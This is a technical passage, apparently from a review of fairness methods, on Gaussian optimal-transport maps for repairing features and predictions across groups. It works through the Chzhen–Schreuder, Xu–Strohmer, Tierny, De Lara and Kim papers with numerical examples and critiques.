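Entropic regularisation, a penalty on plans that are close to deterministic, has a similar effect. Yun (2025) shows in *Spectral Shrinkage of Gaussian Entropic Optimal Transport* that between Gaussians it multiplies the correlation between starting point and destination by

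f(s) = 2s/(√(4s² + ε²) + ε)

in each direction, where s is an eigenvalue of (Σ₀^(1/2)Σ₁Σ₀^(1/2))^(1/2) and ε is the strength of the penalty. The factor is close to 1 when s is much larger than ε and close to 0 when it is much smaller, so the penalty mostly silences the directions with little variance. One decomposition serves for every value of ε, which makes it cheap to try many. The price is that each person now has a random destination. If we replace it with the average destination, the repaired group has too little spread. For the test scores s = 50, and with ε = 10 the repaired standard deviation is 4.5 and not 5.

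#### Fewer directions or fewer parameters

Principal component analysis keeps only the k directions in which the data vary most, and the analyst computes the map in those directions. This requires data from far fewer people, but the analyst must decide what to do with the other directions. Dropping them loses any information they held about the outcome, while keeping them unrepaired leaves any group differences in them.

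A diagonal map rescales each feature separately. With 2,048 features, a full covariance matrix has 2.1 million free parameters and a diagonal one has 2,048. The computation needed for the map also grows linearly with the number of features instead of cubically. *AEGIS* (2026), a method for fine-tuning models that control robots, uses diagonal Gaussian maps for these reasons. Like any feature-by-feature repair, a diagonal map does not remove differences between groups in how features are correlated.

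Gnassounou, Collas and colleagues (2024) use an intermediate structure in Spatio-Temporal Monge Alignment, which aligns brain recordings with maps that act as short filters. A shorter filter has fewer parameters and less random error, but it cannot represent the true map exactly. They add that perfect alignment may not be desirable, because it can remove the information that separates the classes.

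### Checking the result

The first check is whether each group's data are normally distributed. If they are, the squared standardised distance (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, whatever the correlations. With two features, 5% of people should exceed 5.99 and 0.1% should exceed 13.8. The extremes are more informative than the middle. In a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same covariance, 5.4% exceed 5.99, close to the 5% expected, but 1.8% exceed 13.8.

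Normality tests reject normality over trivial departures in a group of 100,000 and miss serious departures in a group of 50, so measuring the size of the departure is more useful. *Relative Wasserstein Angle and the Problem of the W₂-Nearest Gaussian Distribution* (2026) measures it as the W₂ distance to the nearest Gaussian. The nearest Gaussian is easy to find for one feature, but for several features the method has to search over covariance matrices, alternating between a transport step and a new estimate of the covariance.

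The features also don't have to be normal, since the map can align groups that share a skewed shape. A more direct check of alignment is Feldman and colleagues' test, which tries to predict the group from the repaired features. The test has to use people whose data were not used to estimate the map, because the map matches the groups' moments in the data used to estimate it. An analyst can split the data into three parts, estimate the map on the first, train the classifier on the second, and measure its balanced error rate on the third. With 500 held-out people from each group, the standard error of that rate is about 1.6 percentage points.

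The model has to be nonlinear. Linear discriminant analysis, for example, weights the features by Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), which is zero once the means agree, so it can't detect any difference that remains after the moments are matched. In the earlier example of a normal group and a two-humped group with equal means and variances, the best single cutoff identifies the group correctly 55% of the time, while a rule that separates the middle and the extremes from the rest reaches 63%. Boosted trees or a random forest can learn such a rule.

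### Local Gaussian maps for clustered data

When the features form clusters, one affine map cannot align them all. *Local Bures-Wasserstein Transport* (Hoyos-Idrobo, 2019) uses several maps. The method fits a mixture of k Gaussians to each group, pairs the components across the two groups to minimise the total squared distance between paired means, and computes one Gaussian map for each pair. To repair a person's features, it finds the component the person most probably belongs to and applies that component's map. For fairness, the method maps both components in a pair to their barycentre.

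Hoyos-Idrobo first tried this on point clouds shaped like a cat, a rabbit and a tooth, each with about 10,000 points. The method needed about 20 components to reproduce the intermediate shapes, a fifth as many as competing methods, and was on average 80 times faster than a linear version of the alternative.

The fairness tests used records of income, credit and reoffending, and a table of wines grouped into red and white. Hoyos-Idrobo reduced each table to between 2 and 30 principal components, estimated the maps on 70% of the data and tested them on the rest, over ten random splits. The measure of unfairness was the largest distance between the diagonal and a curve that plots one group's acceptance rate against the other's at every cutoff. This distance is zero under demographic parity.

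Repair reduced unfairness for logistic regression with no significant loss of predictive performance. For boosted trees, it reduced both unfairness and performance. For random forests and nearest-neighbour models, it did not reduce unfairness. Perfectly aligned features would give parity for every model, so the repaired features must still have carried information about the group, which the more flexible models used.

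The pairing may be part of the reason, because it does not account for how many people each component holds. If 70% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 belong to the upper of two clusters, the same shares land in the upper cluster of the common target, so a cutoff between the clusters still accepts 70% of one group and 50% of the other. The method also assumes that both groups have the same number of clusters. Hoyos-Idrobo acknowledges this limitation, and on most of the datasets a standard criterion for choosing the number gave different values for the two groups.

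Local maps also make the problem of small groups worse, because each cluster needs its own covariance matrix. With 30 principal components and ten clusters, each group requires estimating 4,650 distinct covariance entries, and the German credit table has only 1,000 people in total.

### Estimating curved maps

A general transport map would avoid these assumptions, but it needs far more data. Flamary and colleagues cite a lower bound under which its error falls no faster than n^(−1/d), for n people and d features. With ten features, halving the error would take 1,024 times as many people, versus four times as many for the Gaussian map. Clusters are difficult for general maps too, because the optimal map must be discontinuous if the target splits into separate pieces. *Statistical Inference for Optimal Transport Maps* reports that confidence statements for such maps are mostly not yet possible.

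The map is easier to estimate when it is smooth. *The Fundamental Limits of Valid Transport Map Estimation* (2026) describes the standard condition, that the map is the gradient of a smooth function that curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Under this condition, a small error in the target distribution causes only a small error in the map, so estimating the map is no harder than estimating the target in W₂ distance. *Deep Barycentric Regression for Optimal Transport Map Estimation and Its Statistical Optimality* (2026) turns this kind of theory into a practical method. It computes the optimal plan between the two samples, averages the destinations the plan gives each person, and trains a neural network to predict that average from the person's features. The network then applies to new people, and its error falls at the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

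Even at the best possible rate, the estimated map approaches the true one slowly when there are many features. With a few hundred people and dozens of features, an analyst has to choose between a nonlinear map with large random error and a Gaussian map, whose error from assuming the wrong shape does not shrink with more data.

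## 2020 to 2026: affine repair of whole feature tables

How much accuracy demographic parity costs has an exact answer in a simple linear model with normal features. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, study outcomes of the form

Y = β·X + b_s + noise,

where X is a list of normally distributed features with mean zero, β holds their weights, and b_s is a constant that depends on the group s. The features have the same distribution in every group, so only the constants create a disparity.

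### The price of parity in a linear model

Let Y be a salary, with the constants from the earlier example, $40,000 for 40% of workers and $50,000 for the other 60%. The best predictor under parity keeps the weights β and gives everyone the average constant, $46,000. This raises the mean squared error by the variance of the constants, 0.4 × 0.6 × 10,000², or about $4,900 squared.

Chzhen and Schreuder also work out what a partial repair costs, and here they don't need the linear model. They measure unfairness by U, the weighted average squared W₂ distance from each group's predictions to the barycentre. Among all predictors with at most a share α of the original unfairness, the most accurate one gives each person

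√α × (the original prediction) + (1 − √α) × (the best prediction under parity),

and its added error is (1 − √α)² times the price of full parity. With α = ½ that is only 8.6% of the full price. Some of this bargain comes from the units. U is a squared distance, so halving it leaves 71% of the original gap, and in the salary example the constants would still be about $7,100 apart. Closing half the gap means setting α = ¼, which costs a quarter of the full price.

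More data do not reduce the error that parity adds. Chzhen and Schreuder prove that, up to a constant factor, any method that reliably meets the constraint has an error at least as large as the larger of two terms. The first, σ²(p + K)/n, is the error from estimating p weights and K group constants from n people when the noise has variance σ². The second, (1 − √α)²U, is the error added by parity. With noise of $10,000, ten features and two groups, the square root of the estimation term is about $1,100 for 1,000 workers and about $110 for 100,000 workers. The square root of the parity term stays at $4,900 under full parity.

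A model fitted to a sample also needs a safety margin to meet the constraint. The simple method fits the model by least squares and pulls the estimated constants together by the factor √α. In simulations with 500 people, ten features and five groups, it exceeded the permitted unfairness in almost half the runs. A version that pulls the constants closer together, by an amount that depends on the noise, met the constraint but had a higher error. The results hardly changed when the group sizes went from 100 each to 5, 45, 100, 100 and 250. However, the error measure weights groups by size, so the group of five had 1% of the weight, and a large error for that group would have had little effect on the total.

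The weak point is the assumption that the features are unrelated to group. On data about crime rates in US communities, Chzhen and Schreuder first subtracted each group's feature means so that the assumption held on average. Their linear method then equalised the groups' average predictions but did not change the shapes of the distributions, and it could not reach very low unfairness. A random forest followed by rank matching did better at every level of unfairness.

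### Error and disparity on a straight line

Xu and Strohmer prove a similar result for models that predict several numbers at once. Let L be the root mean square difference between a predictor's outputs and the best unconstrained predictions. Let D be the root mean square W₂ distance between the groups of two people drawn at random, and let V be the smallest L that achieves parity. Their theorem states that every predictor satisfies

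L + D/√2 ≥ V,

with equality exactly when each group's predictions have moved the same fraction t of the way from the unconstrained predictions to the barycentre. At that point L = tV and D/√2 = (1 − t)V, so the best available combinations of error and disparity lie on a straight line.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. L is the distance from the best predictions to the chosen ones, and D/√2 is the distance from the chosen ones to their own barycentre. Moving the chosen predictions to that barycentre would achieve parity, and reaching parity from the best predictions takes a distance of at least V, so L + D/√2 ≥ V. With one output, the formula of Chzhen and Schreuder gives the same line after we take square roots, with t = 1 − √α.

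The line is straight only when we plot the square root of the added mean squared error. The added error is t²V², so each equal step towards parity adds more error than the one before.

The theorem as stated does not hold for three or more groups with several outputs. The proof assumes that D²/2 equals the average squared distance from the groups to their barycentre. This is true for one output or for two groups, but otherwise the curvature of the space of Gaussians can make D smaller. Suppose a model predicts two numbers for three equally large groups. In each group the predictions are normal with mean zero and standard deviations of 3 and 1 along two perpendicular axes, which are turned by 0°, 60° and 120° in the three groups. The barycentre is a round normal distribution with standard deviation 2, so V = √2 ≈ 1.41. The unrepaired predictor has L = 0 and D/√2 ≈ 1.36, which is below V. The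 violation is small here, and the experiments below all use two groups.

### The pseudo-barycentre

Xu and Strohmer repair a whole table by sending each group through its Gaussian map to the Gaussian barycentre, whatever the distribution of the data. They call the result the pseudo-barycentre, and it equals the true barycentre when the groups are Gaussian. Their first algorithm repairs the features in up to five steps.

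1. Compute each group's mean and covariance, and find the common covariance Σ by inserting a starting matrix into the barycentre equation repeatedly until it stops changing.
2. Compute one matrix A_z for each group z, which carries that group's covariance to Σ.
3. Subtract the group's mean from each row, multiply by (1 − t)I + tA_z, and add the overall mean.
4. If some columns were originally binary, round them at random to 0 or 1.
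5. If the table has to include the group label, replace it with a value that moves a fraction t of the way towards the average label.

The first step uses the slower of the two iterations compared earlier, although with two groups the path formula would do.

In the third step, the printed rule gives every group the overall mean whatever the value of t, so the difference in means disappears even at t = 0, when the data should not change. To follow the theory, a partial repair must also move the mean by the fraction t, to (1 − t)m_z + tm, where m_z is the group's mean and m the overall mean. For the earlier test scores, with 20% of people in group 0, the difference in means accounts for most of V² (16 out of 20).

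The rounding step also needs care because it can bring back part of the gap between groups that the repair removed. The printed rule divides each repaired value by the range of that column within the person's group and uses the result as the probability of a 1. Suppose a table has a single binary column, which equals 1 for half of group 0 and a fifth of group 1, and the groups are equally large. The repair sends the zeros and ones of group 0 to −0.10 and 0.80, and those of group 1 to 0.125 and 1.25. Both groups now have mean 0.35 and standard deviation 0.45, but their ranges are 0.90 and 1.125. With probabilities cut off at 0 and 1, rounding gives 44% ones in group 0 and 29% in group 1, which is about half of the original gap. Rescaling both groups with the same minimum and maximum avoids this and gives 33% in each.

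### Why the outcomes change too

A model that receives only aligned features satisfies parity whatever outcomes it learned from, but a model that also receives the group label may not. Xu and Strohmer therefore change the outcomes Y too. In their extreme case, the outcome is a multiple of the label, so a model that receives the label can predict the outcome perfectly and reproduce the whole disparity, however well the features are aligned.

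Their second algorithm therefore transforms Y with its own affine map for each group. It follows the same steps as the first algorithm, except that it starts from the covariance of the predictable part of Y, which is

Cov(Y, X̃) Cov(X̃)⁻¹ Cov(X̃, Y)

within each group, where X̃ denotes the repaired features. For example, let the predictable part of a single outcome have standard deviation 2 in group 0 and 4 in group 1, and let the unpredictable part have standard deviation 2 in both. With equally large groups, the common value is 3, so the algorithm multiplies the outcomes by 1.5 in group 0 and by 0.75 in group 1. The predictable parts now agree. The outcomes as a whole do not, because their standard deviations are 4.2 and 3.4, but the best possible prediction has the same distribution in both groups even for a model that knows the label.

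A model that fits badly and takes the label as input has no such guarantee. Changing the outcomes does not improve accuracy for a model without the label either, because training on the original outcomes by definition aims at the best prediction of them from X̃.

Xu and Strohmer describe two alternatives. An analyst who is sure that no model will receive the label can repair the features and leave Y alone, which keeps more accuracy. An organisation that publishes a table without knowing which column others will predict can run the first algorithm on features and outcomes together, which gives the strongest protection but loses the most accuracy.

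### Is the repair optimal?

Matching scores to the barycentre gives the most accurate predictor under parity, but it happens after training. Xu and Strohmer wanted to get the same predictor from a model trained on repaired data. For normal data, the map from each group's best predictions to their barycentre is affine, so mapping values and then averaging them gives the same result as averaging first. Applying the map to the outcomes before training therefore changes the best prediction in the same way as applying it to the predictions afterwards. They use this to prove that, for normal groups, no other repaired features and outcomes that meet their parity condition allow a lower squared error.

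The theorem needs a condition that the paper omits. In the earlier example, two equally large groups have two standard normal features, with a correlation of 0.5 in group 0 and −0.5 in group 1. If the outcome is the first feature plus noise, predicting with that feature alone satisfies parity without adding error, because its distribution is the same in both groups. But the map to the barycentre subtracts 0.29 times the second feature from the first in group 0 and adds it in group 1. A model without the group label cannot undo this, and its mean squared error is at least 0.067 higher than necessary, where the predictable part of the outcome has variance 1. The Cholesky map with the first feature first also aligns the two groups but leaves the first feature unchanged, so it adds no error.

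The proof assumes that every other aligned version of the features can be computed from the barycentre version alone, but in this example the computation also requires the person's group. With a single outcome, the theorem does hold if the groups' best linear rules on the repaired features are the same up to a positive factor and a constant. An analyst can check this by fitting a regression to each group's repaired data and comparing the coefficients.

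Two weaker results hold for data that are not normal. If we apply the method to a model's predictions, the pseudo-barycentre has the lowest squared error among all predictors whose means and covariances agree across groups. The proof fixes a common covariance, uses Gelbrich's bound to show that the affine map reaches it with the smallest mean squared change, and then chooses the best common covariance, which is the same problem as for normal groups. For repaired tables, Xu and Strohmer prove a similar result under two further assumptions: the predictable part of the outcome is linear in the features, and no other repair preserves information that theirs loses. The example above violates the second assumption, even though its data are normal.

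In either case, the guarantee covers only means and covariances. Xu and Strohmer say this is enough to hide group differences from methods that use nothing else, and they give principal component analysis and k-means clustering as examples. They are right about principal component analysis, but k-means depends on the whole distribution. For the earlier pair of a normal and a two-humped group with equal means and variances, k-means with two clusters puts the centres at ±0.80 in the normal group and ±0.91 in the other.

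### Experiments on four datasets

Xu and Strohmer tested the method on four datasets that fairness researchers often use, always with two groups.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Outcome | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 162,805 | 16 | Income above $50,000 | Men and women |
| COMPAS | 26,390 | 7 | Violent reoffending | Black and white defendants |
| LSAC | 20,454 | 9 | Law students' grades | White and non-white students |
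| CRIME | 1,994 | 97 | Crimes per 100,000 residents | US communities above and below 30% Black |

The Adult count is exactly five times the 32,561 records in the dataset's standard training file, so it probably includes each person five times.

The experiments used logistic regression and random forests on Adult and COMPAS, and linear regression and a small neural network on LSAC and CRIME. The paper describes the design as five-fold cross-validation with half the data for training and half for testing. Linear regression on LSAC used 90% of the data for training because the comparison method was so slow.

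Every experiment included a model trained on the original data and one trained without the group column. The classification experiments also included two earlier data-repair methods, by Zemel and colleagues (2013) and Calmon and colleagues (2017). Accuracy was the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and disparity was how far the ratio of the groups' positive rates lies above 1. A ratio that just meets the 80% rule gives a disparity of 0.25.

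The affine repair brought the disparity on Adult and COMPAS close to zero with both models and kept accuracy relatively high. It had lower disparity and higher accuracy than the method of Calmon and colleagues. The method of Zemel and colleagues gave results near the curve that the affine repair traces as t goes from 0 to 1, but a user cannot choose where on the curve those results will be. Deleting the group column removed much of the disparity on Adult but little on COMPAS.

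For regression, Xu and Strohmer compared affine repair with the exact rank matching of Chzhen and colleagues, applied to the model's scores. They measured disparity as the largest gap between the groups' acceptance rates over all cutoffs. With linear regression, affine repair did slightly better than exact matching on LSAC and slightly worse on CRIME. With the neural network, the order was reversed. Exact matching ought to do better on data that aren't normal, and Xu and Strohmer suggest that it sometimes did worse because it overfitted the training sample. That is plausible for CRIME, which has only 997 training records, but they did not test it.

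They also predicted eleven outcomes at once on CRIME, most of them house prices, rents and other facts about the local housing market. Deleting the group column removed almost none of the disparity. Repairing the features and outcomes before training worked about as well as repairing the predictions afterwards. They could not include the exact method in the comparison because there are no ranks to match when there are several outcomes.

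The neural network's results varied irregularly with t. Because the data are repaired before training, each value of t requires a new model, and each of the 50 networks started from different random weights. An analyst choosing t from such a curve would need to average several training runs.

### The timing gap

The largest difference between the methods was in computing time on a 2019 laptop.

| Dataset | Training records | Test records | Affine repair | Exact score matching |
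|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRIME | 997 | 997 | 3.7 s | 78 s |
| LSAC | 18,408 | 2,046 | 0.81 s | 6,381 s |

Xu and Strohmer conclude that their method is thousands of times faster on LSAC, but matching scores in one dimension only requires sorting them. Chzhen and colleagues' published algorithm sorts each group's N scores once, which takes on the order of N log N operations. Each new person then requires a search through a sorted list, which takes on the order of log N operations. For LSAC, that is roughly 260,000 comparisons to sort the training scores and a few tens of thousands to process the test records, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

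The growth in running time also suggests that the implementation was inefficient. LSAC has about ten times as many records as CRIME, so sorting would take about 13 times as long and comparing every pair of records about 105 times as long. The measured time grew 82-fold, which suggests that the code went through most of the sample again for each person. A better implementation would probably have removed nearly all of the gap.

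The time affine repair takes depends mainly on the number of features, so it took longer on the small CRIME table, which has 97 columns, than on LSAC, which has nine. A table needs repairing only once, while scores need it for every new model, but this advantage matters little if matching the scores takes a fraction of a second. In practice, repairing the table is mainly useful when a model has several outputs or when data pass between organisations.

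### Standardising the score within each group

When the data are normal and the model is linear with one output, exact demographic parity is possible without repairing the feature table. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models Under Demographic Parity Constraint* (Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, AAAI 2026) drops the assumption that features are unrelated to group. In its model, each group s has its own feature means μ_s and covariance Σ_s, and the outcome is a sum of the features with weights β, plus a term for the group. The best unconstrained score is then normal in each group, with mean m_s and standard deviation σ_s = √(βᵀΣ_sβ).

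The best prediction under parity for a person with features x in group s is

m̄ + (σ̄/σ_s) β·(x − μ_s),

where m̄ and σ̄ are the averages of m_s and σ_s, weighted by group size. In other words, the method standardises each person's score within their group and then gives all groups the same mean and spread. This is the one-feature Gaussian map to the barycentre, applied to the score. Partial repair replaces m̄ and σ̄ with values between the group's own and the average. The result is still a linear model in each group, with all the feature weights multiplied by σ̄/σ_s and a new constant, so anyone can read off how parity changed the coefficients. It works with any fitted linear model and requires no retraining.

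Unlike the full covariance map, this method aligns only one weighted sum of the features and leaves all the others as they were, because it depends on Σ_s only through the number σ_s. In the example with correlations of 0.5 and −0.5, a model that adds the two features has a score with standard deviation 1.73 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. The method multiplies the weights by 0.79 in group 0 and 1.37 in group 1, which gives both groups a standard deviation of 1.37. The full covariance map gives exactly the same scores here, because the weight vector lies along one of the principal axes that the groups share.

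If a model uses only the first feature, its score already has the same distribution in both groups. Standardising the score therefore changes nothing and adds no error, whereas repairing the table adds the error of 0.067 computed above. However, the repaired table also gives parity to a second model that uses the difference between the features, which would otherwise need its own correction.

Tierny and colleagues then split the unfairness U of a linear model into four parts:

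- the direct effect of the group term,
- differences between groups in the average features,
- an interaction between the group term and the average features, which is negative if they push in opposite directions,
- differences in the spread of the scores, which come from the covariances.

The first three add up to the variance of the group means, and the last is the variance of the group standard deviations. For the test scores, these two variances are 16 and 4, which add up to V² = 20. Chzhen and Schreuder's model contains only the direct effect. A 2023 method by Fukuchi and Sakuma allows average features to differ between groups, but not covariances.

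They compared the methods on CRIME, law school data and records of more than 130,000 intensive care patients. For the intensive care data, the task was to predict a blood pressure reading, and ethnicity defined the groups. The table gives averages over 50 runs. The error is the root mean squared error, whose units differ between datasets, and the gap is the largest difference in acceptance rates between groups at any cutoff.

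| Method | CRIME, error | CRIME, gap | Law school, error | Law school, gap | Intensive care, error | Intensive care, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 10.3 | 0.15 |
| Without the group column | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 10.3 | 0.14 |
| Chzhen and Schreuder | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 10.3 | 0.14 |
| Fukuchi and Sakuma | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 12.5 | 0.13 |
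| Tierny and colleagues | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 10.4 | 0.03 |

On the law school data, most of the disparity comes directly from the group term, and averaging the constants removes nearly as much of it as the full method does. On CRIME, the features differ between groups, so averaging the constants barely helps. Achieving parity there also raises the error to about a quarter above that of ordinary regression. The remaining gap of 0.12 on CRIME comes partly from chance, since two finite samples never match exactly, and partly from the scores not being normal. Matching the scores by rank would remove the second part.

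## 2021 to 2026: reading the repaired features as counterfactuals

The Gaussian map pairs each person in group 0 with a set of feature values in group 1, which can be read as what that person would have looked like as a member of group 1. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) applied this reading to the body measurements of 260 women and 247 men. For a man who weighs 80 kg and is 190 cm tall, the optimal map between the two samples gave 59 kg and 177 cm as his measurements as a woman, whereas changing only his sex would have produced a woman of very unusual height and weight.

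With two groups, a person x and the counterpart T(x) receive the same repaired features, so any model that uses only those features gives them the same output. If T(x) is what the person would have been in the other group, feature repair gives a guarantee about individuals as well as groups.

### Structural causal models and counterfactual fairness

A structural causal model is a list of equations, one for each feature. Each equation gives the feature as a function of its direct causes, which may include the group and other features, and of a noise term that stands for everything the table does not record. For example, let S be 0 or 1 depending on the group, and let

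X₁ = 2S + U₁,
X₂ = 0.5X₁ + S + U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are the noise terms.

We find a person's counterfactual by working out their noise terms, changing the group and recomputing the features. Someone in group 0 at (1, 3) has U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 2.5. In group 1, the same noise gives X₁ = 3 and X₂ = 1.5 + 1 + 2.5 = 5. The second feature rises by 2, of which 1 comes directly from the change of group and 1 from the rise in the first feature.

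Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017. It requires a model to give the same prediction to a person and to their counterfactual. To compute the counterfactual, one must know the equations of the causal model. De Lara and colleagues point out that several causal models can fit the same data but imply different counterfactuals, and that no test on the data can determine which model is true. They therefore propose replacing the causal model with a transport map between the observed groups.

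### When optimal transport gives the causal answer

Their main theorem states when the optimal map for squared distance gives exactly the causal counterfactuals. It needs these conditions:

- No feature influences the group, and no hidden cause influences both the group and the features.
- The causal graph has no loops.
- A person's group and features determine their noise terms, so everyone has a single counterfactual.
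- The features have a density and finite variances in each group.
- The causal change, meaning the rule that turns a person's features into their counterfactual features, is the gradient of a convex function.

By the first condition, the counterfactual features of group 0 have the same distribution as the observed features of group 1, so the causal change is a transport map. By Brenier's theorem, the only transport map that is the gradient of a convex function is the optimal one.

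De Lara and colleagues argue that race, gender and age usually satisfy the first condition, because no other variable in a typical dataset causes them. But how people are selected into the dataset can still violate the condition. For example, one of their datasets contains only students admitted to US law schools. If schools admitted two groups by different standards, the students' noise terms would depend on group.

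The equations above satisfy all the conditions when the noise has a density and finite variance and does not depend on the group. The causal change adds 2 to both features for everyone, and a shift is the gradient of a convex function. The groups have the same covariance matrix, so A is the identity and the Gaussian map is the same shift. The result holds for every linear model in which the group only adds constants. An analyst who knows that the model has this form does not need to know its coefficients, because the counterfactual change equals the difference between the group means.

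To show where the result fails, De Lara and colleagues use the equations X₁ = U₁ and X₂ = SX₁² + U₂. The causal change sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₂ + x₁²). Its matrix of partial derivatives, [[1, 0], [2x₁, 1]], is not symmetric, so the change is not a gradient and cannot be the optimal map. If both noise terms are standard normal, a person at (2, 0) has the counterfactual (2, 4), and a person at (0, 0) does not move. The Gaussian map, which uses only means and covariances, sends them to (2, 1) and (0, 1).

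The failure can also occur when the causal change is linear. If X₂ = SX₁ + U₂ instead, both groups are normal and the causal change has matrix [[1, 0], [1, 1]]. The Gaussian map aligns the groups perfectly, but its matrix is [[0.89, 0.45], [0.45, 1.34]]. It sends the person at (2, 0) to (1.79, 0.89), while the true counterfactual is (2, 2). It also changes the first feature, which the group does not affect.

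Suppose each feature is a linear function of the features before it in the causal order, plus independent normal noise, with coefficients that may differ between groups. The causal change is then the Cholesky map L₁L₀⁻¹ described earlier, whose matrix has only zeros above the diagonal. The Gaussian map's matrix is symmetric, so the two maps can agree only if L₁L₀⁻¹ is diagonal, which happens exactly when the two groups have the same correlations. The Gaussian map therefore gives the causal counterfactuals in this model only if the groups differ in nothing but the mean and spread of each feature. An analyst can check this by comparing the two correlation matrices.

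### Moving features along a causal graph

When the correlations differ and the causal order is known, the natural alternative is the sequential transport of Fernandes Machado and colleagues, which moves causes before their effects. They move the first feature by matching ranks, as in one-feature repair. For each later feature, they find the person's rank among group 0 members with similar values for that feature's direct causes, then take the value at the same rank among group 1 members whose values for those causes are similar to the person's new ones.

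A chapter of their companion e-book, *Optimal Transport*, contains a Gaussian example with two features. Group 0 has means (−1, 4), standard deviations of 1.2 and a correlation of 0.5. Group 1 has means (1.5, 6.5), standard deviations of 0.9 and a correlation of −0.4. A person in group 0 at (−2.2, 3) is below the group's average on both features.

Suppose the first feature causes the second. The person is one standard deviation below the mean on the first feature, so it becomes 0.60. Members of group 0 who share the person's original first value average 3.4 on the second feature, with a standard deviation of 1.04, so the person is 0.38 standard deviations below them. Members of group 1 with a first value of 0.60 average 6.86, with a standard deviation of 0.82, so the second feature becomes 6.54. (These standard deviations follow from σ√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. The formula that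 Fernandes Machado and colleagues print agrees with it only if the causing feature has variance 1.)

| Assumption | New first feature | New second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Gaussian map, no causal order | 0.85 | 6.10 |
| First feature causes second | 0.60 | 6.54 |
| Second feature causes first | 1.24 | 5.75 |

All three maps carry group 0 exactly onto group 1, but with a pass mark of 6.5 on the second feature, the person passes only if the first feature causes the second. The two features are positively correlated in group 0 and negatively correlated in group 1, so in that case the person's low value on the first feature raises their value on the second.

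Sequential transport also lets an analyst explain a change in a model's score step by step. In a simulated example by Fernandes Machado and colleagues, a person in group 0 has a score of 18%, and their counterfactual in group 1 has a score of 61% if the first feature causes the second. The 43-point increase is the sum of −11 from the group label, +16 from the first feature and +38 from the second. If the second feature causes the first, the counterfactual score is 56%, about the same as with joint optimal transport.

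They then measured how much the average predicted probability of the outcome changes when each member of the disadvantaged group is replaced by their counterfactual. The comparison included Fairadapt, a method by Plečko and Meinshausen that follows a causal graph using quantile regression. The models in this table take the group label as an input.

| Data | Outcome | Joint optimal transport | Sequential transport | Fairadapt |
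|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, Black students | First-year grade above the median | +0.37 | +0.37 | +0.38 |
| Adult, women | Income above $50,000 | +0.17 | +0.29 | +0.24 |
| COMPAS, non-white defendants | Reoffending within two years | −0.07 | +0.02 | −0.02 |

The methods' agreement on the average change in the law school data is no evidence that they send individuals to the same place. Any exact transport map gives the mapped group the other group's distribution, and therefore its average score, so the average change equals the gap between the groups' average scores whichever map we use. By the same argument, the disagreement on Adult and COMPAS means that some of the estimated maps did not reproduce the other group's distribution. One possible reason is that both datasets have categorical columns, for which sequential transport draws a category at random from predicted probabilities.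 The assumed graphs may also lack a link.

Fernandes Machado and colleagues also tested wrong causal graphs, and the counterfactuals barely changed. But the two features in that simulation were independent within each group, so wrongly adding an arrow between them could have little effect. The e-book example is a harder case because the correlation changes sign between groups.

### Every fair model matches people across groups

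De Lara and colleagues prove that any classifier with demographic parity is counterfactually fair with respect to some transport-based pairing of the groups. They warn that a company could therefore build the pairing after the fact to suit its model, and they argue that practitioners must be able to justify the pairing they use.

Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Through Matching*, base a training method on the same fact. They prove that if a model f has the same score distribution in both groups, there is a transport map T between the groups' original features with f(x, 0) = f(T(x), 1) for almost everyone. Pairing people who have the same score rank in their own groups gives such a map. Two models that satisfy parity can match people very differently.

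This matters for the test scores from earlier, which are N(50, 10²) in group 0 and N(60, 5²) in group 1. Two models leave group 1's scores unchanged, but one gives group 0 the optimal repaired score and the other gives it the upside-down score. Both satisfy parity, but they treat strong applicants from group 0 differently. Among people whose original score was above 60, group 1 averages 64.0 under both models, while group 0 averages 67.6 under the first and 52.4 under the second.

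Kim and colleagues measure the difference in treatment between matched people by

E|f(X, 0) − f(T(X), 1)|,

averaged over group 0, and call the requirement that it be small matched demographic parity. If this gap is at most δ for any transport map at all, the groups' average scores also differ by at most δ. Conversely, if the total variation distance between the two score distributions is at most δ, some map has a matched gap of at most 2δ.

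The choice of map affects which subgroups are treated fairly. For any subset of people, such as those over 60, Kim and colleagues bound the gap between the groups' average scores within the subset. The bound is the sum of three terms: the root mean square distance between matched people, times a limit on how fast the score can change with the features; the total variation distance between the groups inside the subset; and a multiple of the matched gap. Kim and colleagues use the optimal transport map because moving people less reduces the first term. The other terms can still be large, so even this map doesn't guarantee fairness in every subset.

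They also prove that the optimal map equals the causal counterfactual if the features follow linear causal equations with normal noise and the same coefficients in both groups, and the groups differ only in the constants and in a common factor (σ₀ or σ₁) that multiplies all the noise. The map then multiplies a person's deviation from the group mean by σ₁/σ₀. This is a special case of the rule above because the groups have the same correlations.

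Their method first chooses a map, then trains a model with a penalty on the matched gap. The method leaves everyone's features unchanged and gives the model the group label. In practice, it computes the optimal matching between small random batches from the two groups, without assuming normality.

They tested it on four datasets with small neural networks, repeating each experiment over five random splits. On Dutch census data, with groups defined by gender, they trained every method to the same overall gap in average scores (0.12), then measured the gap in acceptance rates among married and unmarried people.

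| Method | Married | Not married |
|---|---|---|
| Reductions method (Agarwal and colleagues) | 0.258 | 0.061 |
| Penalty on the gap in average scores | 0.372 | 0.131 |
| Adversarial training | 0.237 | 0.095 |
| Matching | 0.204 | 0.068 |

Matching had the smallest gap among married people and came a close second among the unmarried. Its overall accuracy was competitive, but usually slightly lower than the reductions method's.

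Kim and colleagues also compared matching with the joint feature repair of Del Barrio and colleagues at equal gaps in average scores. Matching was more accurate on all four datasets, with 83.5% accuracy against 81.5% on Adult, but only 87.8% against 87.6% on a table of bank customers. The difference is the loss of accuracy, mentioned earlier, from repairing features without tailoring the repair to one model.

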